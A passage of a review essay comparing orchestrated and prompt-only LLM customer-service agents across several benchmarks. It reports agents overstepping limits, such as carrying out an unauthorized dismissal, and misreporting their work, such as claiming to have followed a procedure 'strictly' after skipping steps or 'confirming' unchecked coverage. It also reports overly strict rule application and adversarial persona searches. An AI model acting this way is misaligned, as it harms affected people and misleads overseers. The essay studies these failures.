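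Products also differ in how much they leave to the program. Salesforce's *Architect Deterministic Conversational Flows with Agent Script* describes an agent that asks potential buyers about their needs, timeline, budget and authority to buy. An earlier version relied on the model to keep track of the current step, and it sometimes skipped questions or couldn't resume the procedure after a digression. The new version stores the step in a variable, `current_step`, which a router reads at the start of every turn. But in the published code, the model still decides when a step is complete and then calls the action that changes the variable. The code doesn't check, for example, that the buyer gave a timeline. The program therefore fixes the order of the steps but doesn't guarantee that the agent completes each one. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither offers a controlled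 test.

### A win for the whole-procedure prompt

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) compared the arrangements in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both. They wrote flowcharts for booking a trip (14 boxes), Zoom technical support (14 boxes) and insurance claims (55 boxes). In one condition, the prompt contained the whole flowchart. In the other, LangGraph, a widely used orchestration framework, inserted only the current box's instructions and made an extra call to the model at each branch to choose the route.

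They ran 200 conversations per condition for each flowchart. Claude Sonnet played the customer and also scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on task success, accuracy, consistency, handling of changes, and naturalness. The whole-procedure prompt had the higher average on all five criteria for all three flowcharts. In the table, a conversation counts as a failure if it scored 3 or less for task success.

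| | Failures: whole procedure | Orchestration | Model calls: whole procedure | Orchestration | Cost: whole procedure | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 11.5% | 24.0% | 8.7 | 10.8 | $0.10 | $0.08 |
| Zoom | 0.5% | 9.0% | 6.9 | 9.4 | $0.08 | $0.05 |
| Insurance | 5.0% | 17.0% | 10.0 | 17.3 | $0.22 | $0.17 |

Orchestration needed more calls because of the routing, but it cost less because the model didn't have to reread the whole flowchart each time.

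A Claude judge might favour text that Claude wrote freely, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score all 1,200 conversations again. The whole-procedure prompt was still significantly better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and orchestration wasn't significantly better in any. But the difference in naturalness almost disappeared, so the Claude judge was probably biased on that criterion.

The sample conversations are less convincing than the totals. In one, four friends want to visit Spain, and the orchestrated agent treats their €2,600 budget as the total for the group. Dennis and colleagues blame orchestration for losing information, but the simulated customer had just called it "€2600 total for 4 people" and only later said that it was per person. In another, a Zoom user's microphone doesn't work. Both agents suggest checking the same Mac privacy setting, but only one simulated customer finds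 that this was the problem. The other replies that the browser already has permission.

Differences like these should roughly even out over 200 conversations, so they don't undermine the totals, but they cast doubt on the explanation that orchestration makes the model lose track of the conversation.

The extra routing calls seem a more likely cause. At a branch, the model writes a reply that suits the situation, while a separate call picks the route, and the two can disagree. For example, the agent might present some trips while the router decides that the budget is still missing, so the agent asks for it again. Dennis and colleagues did find loops and repeated questions among the failures. Even a small error rate could add up. If the router had a 3% chance of error at each of the six branching points in the insurance flowchart, the chance of at least one error would be

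$$1 - 0.97^6 \approx 17\%$$

This happens to match the observed failure rate, but it can't be the full explanation, because the travel flowchart had only three such points and a higher failure rate.

### Wins for orchestration

*Beyond IVR* found the opposite on *JourneyBench*, its benchmark of 703 simulated conversations about online orders, loan applications and telecoms. One agent had the whole procedure in its prompt and access to every tool. The other, orchestrated agent was given one section at a time, with only that section's tools. After each tool call, the orchestrating program evaluated the branch condition, such as `riskLevel == 'acceptable'`, without using a model.

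A conversation scored 0 if any tool call was missing, extra or misplaced. Otherwise, its score was the share of tool inputs that were correct. The researchers took each successful scenario and made versions in which a tool failed or the customer lacked a necessary detail.

| | GPT-4o: whole procedure | Orchestration | GPT-4o mini: whole procedure | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
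| A tool fails | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| A detail is missing | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Average for the three industries | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, orchestration, in which a separate program keeps track of the procedure, made no difference when everything went well. It helped by stopping the agent when the agent lacked something the next step required. GPT-4o mini with orchestration did better overall than GPT-4o given the whole procedure.

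In one published example, a server error prevents the agent from verifying a telecom customer, who then asks whether there is an outage in the area. The agent with the whole procedure checks and reports an outage. The orchestrated agent says it has no tool for this, because the program hasn't made that tool available yet. *JourneyBench* counts the first response as a violation. That judgment would be right if the customer had asked for a refund, but a company may be willing to tell anyone about an outage. Orchestration enforces whatever order the procedure's author chose, including any unnecessary restrictions.

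Using a separate program to keep track of the procedure also doesn't prevent errors within a step. In a loan application, the customer gave a credit score of 720, but both kinds of agent used 700, the example value in the tool's description.

The researchers work at Observe.AI, which uses the orchestrated design for more than 6,000 customer calls a day. This shows the design is practical, but it doesn't show how a whole-procedure prompt would perform on the same calls.

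Casella and Wang (2025), in *Performant LLM Agentic Framework for Conversational AI*, also favour having a program track the step. Much like the recipe tracker, their program compares the agent's latest reply with the instructions for the current step and the possible next steps. If no match is close enough, a language model identifies the step. In 100 simulated conversations, the framework's replies had an average similarity of 0.59 to a reference reply, compared with 0.39 for an agent with a single prompt.

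This is weak evidence, because Casella and Wang derived the reference replies from the steps' own instructions. An agent would score higher by reciting its instructions than by putting them in its own words. The results also list 35 replies with a similarity above 0.97 but only 22 above 0.8, which is impossible.

### Why the results differ

The studies score agents differently. Dennis and colleagues used a judge that rated the conversation as a whole, and their published judging prompt doesn't include the flowchart, so an agent could skip a step and still get full marks if the conversation ran smoothly to a clear ending. *JourneyBench* would give the agent zero for a skipped tool call, however good the conversation was.

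In one of the insurance conversations, a customer gives his name and policy number, and the agent that was given the whole procedure replies that it has "confirmed" his Premium coverage. The study had no real company systems, so the agent apparently had no record to check. The conversation still scored 5 out of 5 for task success. A test that required a lookup would have caught the unsupported confirmation. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that orchestration may still be useful when agents have to work with outside systems, as most customer-service agents do.

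The orchestration also differed in how reliably it chose a branch. In *JourneyBench*, code chose the branch from a tool's result, which is reliable if the result is right. LangGraph's routing relied on the model's interpretation of the conversation, which added a chance of error without adding an exact check. ElevenLabs' If steps let a company combine both methods in one procedure, so it can use the model only for conditions that depend on what the customer means.

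Model strength also matters. *Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026) tests six open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters in an agent that guides a person showing a robot arm how to move objects. The person has to start a series of demonstrations, prepare the work area, start and end each demonstration, and then end the series. In the orchestrated version, the model identifies what the person wants to do, code checks whether the current state allows it, and a second model call writes the reply.

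Orchestration raised Llama 3.1 8B's average share of correct actions across five kinds of scenario from 63% to 93%. Qwen3 14B, which reasoned before answering, improved only from 89% to 90%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, also gained little, going from 60% to 65%. In long sessions, it chose the right action only 17% of the time with a single prompt and 21% with orchestration. A likely reason is that the program can check an action against the current state but can't determine what the person meant.

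Orchestration therefore seems to help most when a model understands the user but can't reliably track its place in the procedure. This fits the other results, since *JourneyBench* used models from 2024 and Dennis and colleagues used a stronger one from 2025. Running *JourneyBench* with a current model would help separate the effect of model strength from that of the scoring.

The extra model call also delays each reply. In the robot study, it added 2.5 to 45 seconds per turn, and the delays were longest for the larger models that reasoned first. Garcia and colleagues ran the models on a modest local machine, so a company with better hardware would see shorter delays.

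Procedure length is a less convincing explanation. With the whole flowchart in its prompt, Claude failed less often on the 55-box insurance procedure than on the 14-box travel procedure. The longer flowchart was only about 4,000 tokens, or 2% of what the model could read at once. ASAPP argues that prompts become fragile when they contain hundreds of rules for many procedures, because changing the refund rules, for instance, can affect how the agent verifies identity. These comparisons don't test that claim, because the agents had only one procedure or industry to deal with at a time. TOD-ProcBench is a closer test because it has 55 documents, and even the best model picked the wrong one about 17% of the time.

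### Does orchestration make conversation less natural?

Dennis and colleagues argue that separate instructions for each step constrain the model's style, but their two judges disagreed about this. In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) asked people instead, randomly assigning 66 Farsi speakers to one of three GPT-4o therapy chatbots for eight days. A program controlled the first chatbot's progress through a 12-state procedure. The second chatbot had the same prompts combined into one, and the third had no therapy procedure.

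On a five-point scale, people rated the orchestrated chatbot 3.96 for naturalness and the single-prompt version 3.04. The orchestrated chatbot's messages were also shorter, averaging 230 characters instead of 409, possibly because a model that sees only one stage has less to cover in each message. The shorter messages may have made the conversation feel more natural.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of orchestration, because the orchestrated chatbot also had long-term memory and a better way of choosing exercises. The differences in trust, satisfaction and the other ratings weren't statistically significant. Therapy also differs from customer service, where people may just want a quick answer. Still, the result is evidence that an orchestrated chatbot doesn't have to sound mechanical.

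### Letting the model leave the path within limits

A company can also give the model the whole procedure and use a separate program to block particular mistakes. In FLOWAGENT, the system by Shi and colleagues that attaches preconditions to steps, the program warns the model before it acts which steps aren't available yet. If the model proposes one anyway, the program rejects it and lets the model try again.

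A patient who is booking a hospital appointment can stop to ask about a medical condition, even if the procedure's author didn't plan for that detour. But if the patient asks for the result of the booking before the agent has booked anything, the program blocks any reply that announces one. Unlike a checker that acts only when the agent tries to change a record, the program also controls some of what the agent says.

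Shi and colleagues compared this design with agents that had only a prompt. They did not compare it with step-by-step orchestration. On procedures from their own company, FLOWAGENT with GPT-4o succeeded in 67.7% of conversations, while the best prompt-only agent succeeded in 62.5%. The gap widened when simulated customers changed their minds, skipped ahead or avoided the agent's questions. In those conversations, FLOWAGENT succeeded 32.0% of the time and the prompt-only agent 18.2%. FLOWAGENT's success rate therefore fell by more than half in the harder conversations, although the researchers describe the decline as slight.

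They also tested which stage mattered more, and the answer seems to depend on the procedure. Removing the power to reject steps lowered the success rate on the company's procedures only from 57.3% to 55.7%, while removing the warnings as well lowered it to 43.8%. On conversations based on the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, though, removing the rejections halved the success rate from 16.7% to 8.3%, and removing the warnings as well made little further difference.

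Zhang and colleagues also tested stronger help than a checklist in their simulated purchasing projects. The agent had to do each task once, after any tasks it depended on, and skip cancelled tasks. The figures are for Qwen3-235B without step-by-step reasoning.

| What the program does | Projects without an error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% |
| Shows an accurate checklist | 55% |
| Tells the agent each turn whether the requested task is allowed | 84% |
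| Does this and also refuses forbidden actions | 98% |

A direct instruction worked much better than a checklist the model had to interpret itself. When the model reasoned before each reply, the differences shrank, and the last two arrangements no longer differed significantly.

The 98% reflects the program more than the agent. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an agent that tried to carry out every request would score at least 99% with the same safeguard, because the program would refuse all the wrong ones. *JourneyBench* gives orchestration some of the same advantage, since the program withholds tools that would break the expected order.

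The safeguard worked less consistently elsewhere. On the airline tasks of tau2-bench, it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, but it didn't help a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely broke the policy anyway. In another test, PM-Bench, where the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when to act, enforcing the program's judgement made the smaller model do worse than it did with no help. A program should therefore be allowed to refuse only when it can check the rule reliably.

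Another option is to call the model only when needed. In *Bellman Language Models*, the program sends a prepared message whenever the recorded state determines what to say, and uses the language model for replies that no rule covers. It handled one phone-support conversation without calling the model. *Beyond State Machines* (2026), a study of agents that manage computer networks, includes a design that puts a whole procedure inside one tool. The agent only has to choose the tool and call it once, whereas an agent that reads a procedure of $k$ steps and carries them out itself needs about $k + 1$ rounds of reasoning.

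That would suit the part of the mystery-fee procedure that needs nothing from Sanders. Once he has given his details, a single tool could verify his identity and look up the fee. A second tool could remove the fee, but only if the company's records met the procedure's conditions. With those steps handled by tools, the model could still read the whole procedure and handle any detours in the conversation. The company would still have to check what the model told Sanders.

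## How agents depart from a procedure over a whole conversation

Some errors are hard to see in a single reply. For example, it is an error for Albert Sanders's agent to ask for his membership level without first looking up the reason for the fee, even though the question is polite and belongs to the mystery-fee procedure. Several studies from 2026 check whole conversations for such errors.

### Skipped, collapsed and reordered steps

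In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) sorted the failures of 35 business agents on the platform of their employer, Yellow.ai, by type of error. The agents handled subscriptions, billing disputes and similar requests, with procedures of 3 to 12 steps. The table gives each error's share of the failures before anyone repaired the prompts.

| Error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped lookup | The agent starts on the request without running the authentication check | 34% |
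| Collapsed steps | The agent transfers the customer to a person without trying the self-service steps | 28% |
| Ignored rule | The agent reveals the names of internal variables | 22% |
| Reordered steps | The agent asks why the customer is cancelling before checking eligibility | 16% |

These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often the agents failed.

In three of these errors, the agent chose the wrong next step, possibly because of an earlier mistake. For example, an agent that wrongly treats the customer as already authenticated will skip the check. Revealing a variable name is an error of wording, which can happen even when the agent is at the right step.

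The best evidence on skipped and reordered steps supports using a program that withholds an action until the earlier steps are complete, as in *JourneyBench*. To prevent forbidden wording, a company can use fixed messages or check each reply before sending it.

Agents handling complaints often collapse steps, offering money before they know what went wrong. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* with 2,500 scenarios based on public complaints to airlines, hotels, shops and other businesses. The simulated customers revealed their story gradually. Agents did much better when they had the whole story from the start, so part of the problem was that they didn't ask for it.

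Guidance on procedure raised the average fairness score by 0.40 to 0.47 for each of the four models tested. GPT-5 assigned the scores on a scale of 1 to 5, and its own score as an agent rose from 3.45 to 3.92. Adding guidance based on cases took away most of the gain, and GPT-5 scored only 3.58 with both. The score measures how well the agent treated the customer, so it's only indirect evidence about whether the agent followed the procedure.

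Chaitanya and Gundakaram's remedy is to repair the prompt:

1. A language model turns the company's requirements into test conversations, 52 per agent on average.
2. The agent works through them with made-up lookup results.
3. GPT-4.1 judges whether each conversation meets its criteria.
4. A model edits only the parts of the prompt that caused a failure, and the tests run again.

Rewriting the whole prompt worked less well, because it often broke conversations that had been passing. After the repairs, the agents passed all their tests in 728 of 735 daily runs over three weeks. These runs repeated the simulated tests that had guided the repairs, so the 99% "production reliability" that Chaitanya and Gundakaram report doesn't measure how often the agents followed the procedure with real customers. The result suggests that better instructions can remove many of the step errors a company tests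 for.

### Procedural hallucination

*DialFork* introduces the term "procedural hallucination" for an agent that writes fluent, believable replies while departing from the intended process. Unlike an invented fact or promise, this error doesn't require any reply to be false. The definition starts by describing a procedure as

$$\mathcal{W} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \delta, \mathcal{O}), \qquad \delta: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{U} \to \mathcal{S}$$

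Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the conversation can be in, $\mathcal{A}$ is everything the agent can do (including what it can say), and $\mathcal{O}$ is its objective. The transition function $\delta$ takes the current state and the user's input $\mathcal{U}$ and gives the next state.

Suppose the agent is waiting for Sanders to give his membership level. If he answers "guest", $\delta$ leads to the state in which the agent explains that the fee stays. $\delta$ doesn't allow a move from there to a state in which the agent removes the fee. The choice between the procedure's main branches also depends on the result of the fee lookup. $\delta$ has no separate input for that result, so the state would have to record it.

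The paper distinguishes four types of error:

- **Wrong workflow:** the agent follows a valid procedure for a different request.
- **Wrong step:** the agent skips, repeats, reorders or loops through steps.
- **Wrong goal:** the agent pursues something else, such as collecting feedback.
- **Conflicting goal:** the agent adds a competing aim, such as confirming every detail.

The wrong-step type is the only one that corrupts $\delta$ alone. The two goal errors formally leave $\delta$ intact, so the term covers more than forbidden transitions. In a wrong-workflow error, the agent fails to match the conversation to the right document, while the other types mostly affect which step it chooses.

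To make the test conversations, the researchers had the language model Gemma 4 31B play both the customer and the agent in 24 tasks from *STAR*, the flowchart dataset. The agent first followed the chart to the end. The researchers then restarted the conversation with the same random seed, which reproduced its opening almost exactly, and inserted a hidden instruction telling the agent to deviate. For a conversation with $T$ agent turns, the four starting points for a deviation were

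$$t_k = 1 + \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{(k-1)\,T}{4}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

In a conversation with eight agent turns, the deviations start at turns 1, 3, 5 and 7. Four types of error at four points give 16 altered versions of each of the 2,134 original conversations, for a total of 36,278 conversations including the originals. In one example, a customer called Mark wants to view an apartment. The agent should ask which one, but in the wrong-step version it says it has booked the viewing.

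Before learning how the conversations were made, thirty people scored a sample of them out of 100 for following the procedure. The originals averaged 94, while conversations that deviated from the first turn onward averaged 14, excluding the conflicting-goal type.

Five open-weight models then read complete conversations and looked for deviations. The table shows the percentage of altered conversations they flagged and the percentage of originals they wrongly flagged.

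| Model | Without flowchart: caught | False alarms | With flowchart: caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72 | 20 | 97 | 82 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 83 | 30 | 97 | 54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73 | 10 | 93 | 30 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 78 | 12 | 93 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 18 | 94 | 21 |

The flowchart made every model catch more deviations but also raise more false alarms. If 10% of a company's conversations departed from the procedure, then in every 1,000 conversations, Mistral with the flowchart would catch about 93 of the 100 that did and wrongly flag about 150 of the other 900. Around six in ten of its alarms would be false.

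A much simpler program did about as well without a flowchart. It groups similar turns, learns from correct conversations which group usually follows the previous two, and flags unlikely sequences. The versions tested caught 93% to 95% of deviations and wrongly flagged 12% to 16% of the original conversations. They also work turn by turn, so they could flag a deviation during a live conversation.

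All these methods would probably do worse on mistakes the agent makes without being told to. In these tests, the agent was instructed to keep deviating, and the simulated customer can reveal the error by objecting, as Mark does. A customer would have no reason to object if the agent forgot to check their identity.

### Right classification, wrong action

Shi and colleagues tested 27 models on SAGE, a benchmark covering six kinds of service. On each turn, the agent must label the customer's situation, list the stages of the procedure it passes through, name an action and write a reply. A program called a rule engine works out the correct path and action.

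In the telecom procedure, for example, suppose an annoyed customer under contract wants to change packages, and the company's records list a penalty of 100 for doing so.

1. Three judge models read the conversation and label what the customer wants, which type of package they prefer, whether they accept the agent's offer, and whether they are calm or discontented. The majority decides each label.
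2. The rule engine combines these labels with the records of the contract and the penalty.
3. It follows the procedure's branches for a change, a contract, a penalty and a discontented customer. They end with a transfer to a person.
4. The scoring program compares the agent's answers with this result.

If the judges had labelled the same customer calm, the correct action would have been to change the package. The rule engine follows the chart without error, but its answer depends on how the judges read the customer's mood. Shi and colleagues found that single judges favoured their own replies and differed in strictness, so they use three judges and take a vote, which is still wrong when two judges make the same mistake.

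The table gives average percentages for the 27 models.

| Service | Labels right | Path right | Action right |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce refunds | 88.0 | 66.0 | 29.5 |
| Online education | 80.2 | 67.0 | 43.0 |
| Airline refunds | 72.5 | 64.4 | 29.4 |
| Logistics | 66.9 | 64.3 | 32.3 |
| Telecom packages | 65.9 | 74.6 | 58.7 |
| Property services | 64.0 | 67.2 | 57.1 |
| Average | 72.9 | 67.3 | 41.7 |

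Shi and colleagues conclude that models often understand the customer but fail to work out the right action. Of the three operations, locating the step covers the labels, and choosing the next step covers the action.

Part of this gap arises because a single wrong label can lead to the wrong action. If an agent got each of four labels right 88% of the time, independently, it would get all four right 60% of the time. That figure would fall to 29.5% only with nine or ten labels, so the e-commerce gap probably also includes cases where models had the right labels but chose the wrong action. A better measure would be how often models chose the right action when all their labels were right, which SAGE doesn't report.

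The telecom prompt also sometimes forces the agent to guess. The agent must name an action on every turn, but the only options are to change the package, say goodbye or transfer the customer. On the first turn, the agent may need to ask a question, and it can't know whether the customer will accept an offer it hasn't made.

To reduce these errors, a company could run this kind of rule engine during the conversation, as in orchestration. That would prevent errors in choosing the next step, but some labels could still be wrong.

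SAGE's overall score hides much of the problem. With $C$, $P$ and $A$ for the label, path and action scores, and $Q$ for the quality of the reply, the formulas are

$$\text{logic} = 0.4\,C + 0.4\,P + 0.2\,A, \qquad \text{overall} = 0.8\,\text{logic} + 0.2\,Q$$

The action therefore counts for only 16% of the overall score. E-commerce and telecom have almost the same logic score (67.5 and 67.9), although models chose the right action twice as often in telecom. The path score is also lenient. It measures the share of correct stages that appear in the agent's list, so an agent would get full marks for listing every stage, or for listing the right ones in the wrong order.

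### What happens as conversations get longer

Shi and colleagues also report that performance declines in long conversations. The table shows the average logic score at four points.

| Service | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline refunds | 60.7 | 61.4 | 58.7 | 55.7 |
| E-commerce refunds | 67.5 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 66.6 |
| Property services | 63.9 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
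| Telecom packages | 68.0 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
| Logistics | 58.9 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 60.7 |
| Online education | 67.5 | 69.9 | 72.6 | 75.0 |

Scores fell after turn 5 or turn 10 in four services but kept rising in logistics and online education. Across all six services, the average score fell by less than three points from turn 5 to turn 15.

Shi and colleagues think that models lose track of the current step as the history grows. That would be a failure to locate the step, but the published scores by turn don't separate labels from actions, so they can't confirm this. Conversations that last 15 turns may also be harder from the start. If models do lose track, a record of completed steps should help, as the accurate checklist did for Qwen3-235B in the simulated purchasing projects.

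### Hostile customers and awkward ones

SAGE simulates customers at three levels of difficulty. The average logic score fell from 69.2 with the most cooperative customers to 59.8 with the most hostile, while the reply-quality score fell only from 63.1 to 61.2. A supervisor who judged these conversations by tone would miss most of the decline in logic.

The hostile customers also had different problems, so their hostility may not explain the whole drop. A cooperative customer might ask a routine question, while a hostile one might be in a dispute or an emergency. The logic score fell from 84.0 to 54.5 in logistics, but rose from 46.3 to 60.3 for airline refunds and from 64.4 to 68.8 for property services.

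*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the customer's behaviour. An emotional customer lowered GPT-5.4's success rate by 6 points in telecom tasks and 9 in airline tasks, but not at all in retail. It didn't lower DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate in any of the three. Anger alone therefore seems to harm performance less than the SAGE results suggest.

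Customers who cooperated in an awkward way caused more trouble. To find them, the researchers ran an automatic search:

1. An agent talks to a simulated customer with a given personality.
2. A language model reads the conversations and rewrites the personality to exploit a weakness it finds.
3. Judge models reject the new personality if too many of the agent's failures come from the customer abandoning the goal or making up facts.
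4. The search keeps the personalities that cause the most failures, then tests the best one on new tasks.

The table shows GPT-5.4's success rates. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the drop, in percentage points.

| Service | Ordinary customer | Customer found by search | Interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 81.5% | 56.2% | 12 to 39 |
| Airline | 86.7% | 76.7% | −7 to 28 |
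| Retail | 78.4% | 71.6% | −6 to 20 |
| Banking | 33.3% | 27.5% | −8 to 20 |

Only the telecom interval excludes zero. The telecom drop also appeared in all seven agents tested, ranging from 13 to 39.5 points. But it depended heavily on which model played the customer, shrinking to between 4 and 5 points when two other models played the personality found for GPT-5.4. The figures therefore can't predict how much real customers would lower an agent's success rate.

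The failures appear to be genuine agent errors. Reviewers checked 150 and found that the task was still valid in 148 and that the agent had made an identifiable mistake in 143. The difficult customers often gave little information, added requests one at a time or wanted to deal with a single step. Agents then accepted claims they should have checked, wrongly assumed they lacked a tool, or stopped before considering every option.

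When an agent accepts an unchecked claim, it fails to choose the lookup as its next step, and *PolicyGuard* made such skipped lookups less common. Requests that arrive one at a time are harder to handle. The retail personality treats "anything else?" as a question about the current item only, but it names every remaining request if the agent asks specifically about address, payment and item changes. An agent could ask this before making a change, but Xie and colleagues don't test it as a remedy.

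### Very long rulebooks

The mystery-fee procedure fits on half a page, while *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Its 65 tasks are office work, such as answering the day's email or scheduling exit interviews, with no customer to talk to. The tasks show how agents apply a long rulebook, but not how they would do so while also managing a service conversation.

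Each task changes some of the handbook's rules, so an agent can't rely on having seen a similar task. Programs check an average of 13 requirements per task, including things the agent must not do. The best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of trials. The best configuration from another company did so in 23.5%.

As with *CXBENCH*, one failed requirement fails the run. Allowing one failure raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%. Panavas and colleagues didn't compare long and short versions of the same handbook, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the handbook's length.

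Their examples are more useful for customer service. In one, the handbook allows an agent to start dismissing an employee only with written authorization from either of two named people. A different person, a vice-president, emails an order to dismiss someone. In one run, GPT-5.5 looked for the authorization, found none, and carried out the dismissal anyway. A customer who says that a supervisor has already approved a refund would put an agent in a similar position.

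In a finance task, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had approved a $7,500 item. The approver was the junior analyst who had incurred the expense, but the model mistook the analyst for the company's controller and cleared the item. In a medical task, a lab result was one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure "strictly". Almost every failed run ended with a similar claim.

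In all these cases, the agent chose an action that the rules forbade, and in the case of the false report, its wording was also at fault. More reasoning didn't reliably help. It raised Opus 4.8's score by 3 points, made no difference to GPT-5.5's and lowered GLM 5.2's by almost 3. Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important rules outside the model, though they don't test this. The evidence for this approach comes from systems like *PolicyGuard*, which made GPT-5.4's refusals more reliable.

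### When following the script is the mistake

An agent can also apply a rule too strictly. In a retail conversation published by Xie and colleagues, a customer wanted to send a laptop order to a New York address and swap the laptop for another model. The shop limited how often a customer could change the items in an order. The agent wrongly applied this limit to the address as well, so it made the customer choose one of the two changes. It made both changes when an ordinary customer asked for them.

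The agent identified what the customer wanted but chose the wrong step. A checker that only blocks forbidden changes can't fix this, because the agent proposed too little. This may be one reason *PolicyGuard* improved refusals much more than permitted changes.

Sometimes the written rule is out of date. In one handbook task, the exit interview procedure's author has amended it by email, and the person making the request says to follow the email. An agent that follows the original text fails. The agent therefore has to work out who has the authority to change a rule, because it should follow the author's email but not the vice-president's order.

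An agent can err by transferring a customer to a person when it shouldn't, or by failing to transfer when it should. *PRISM* treats a transfer as an error if the agent hasn't tried the self-service steps, while SAGE's telecom procedure requires a transfer for a discontented customer who faces a penalty. These rules are compatible because each procedure specifies when to transfer. Deciding whether to transfer is harder when the procedure doesn't cover the customer's situation.

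Suppose Sanders says that he never placed the order and thinks someone has stolen his card. Under the mystery-fee procedure, the agent still tells him that a guest has to pay. An agent could locate the right step, choose the prescribed next one and word it perfectly, and still fail him. If the procedure is taken as complete, a transfer to the fraud team would be the error under *DialFork*'s definition, because $\delta$ contains no such step.

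The procedure's author can add a branch that transfers any customer to a person if they report fraud or a problem the steps don't cover. The tests described here offer little evidence of how well agents would use such a branch, because they mostly reward transfers only where a procedure already calls for them. The agent would have to judge whether the condition applied, and it might transfer a customer just because the conversation was difficult. A company could test for missed and unnecessary transfers by mixing simulated customers who need a person with equally insistent ones who don't, then counting the transfers in each group.
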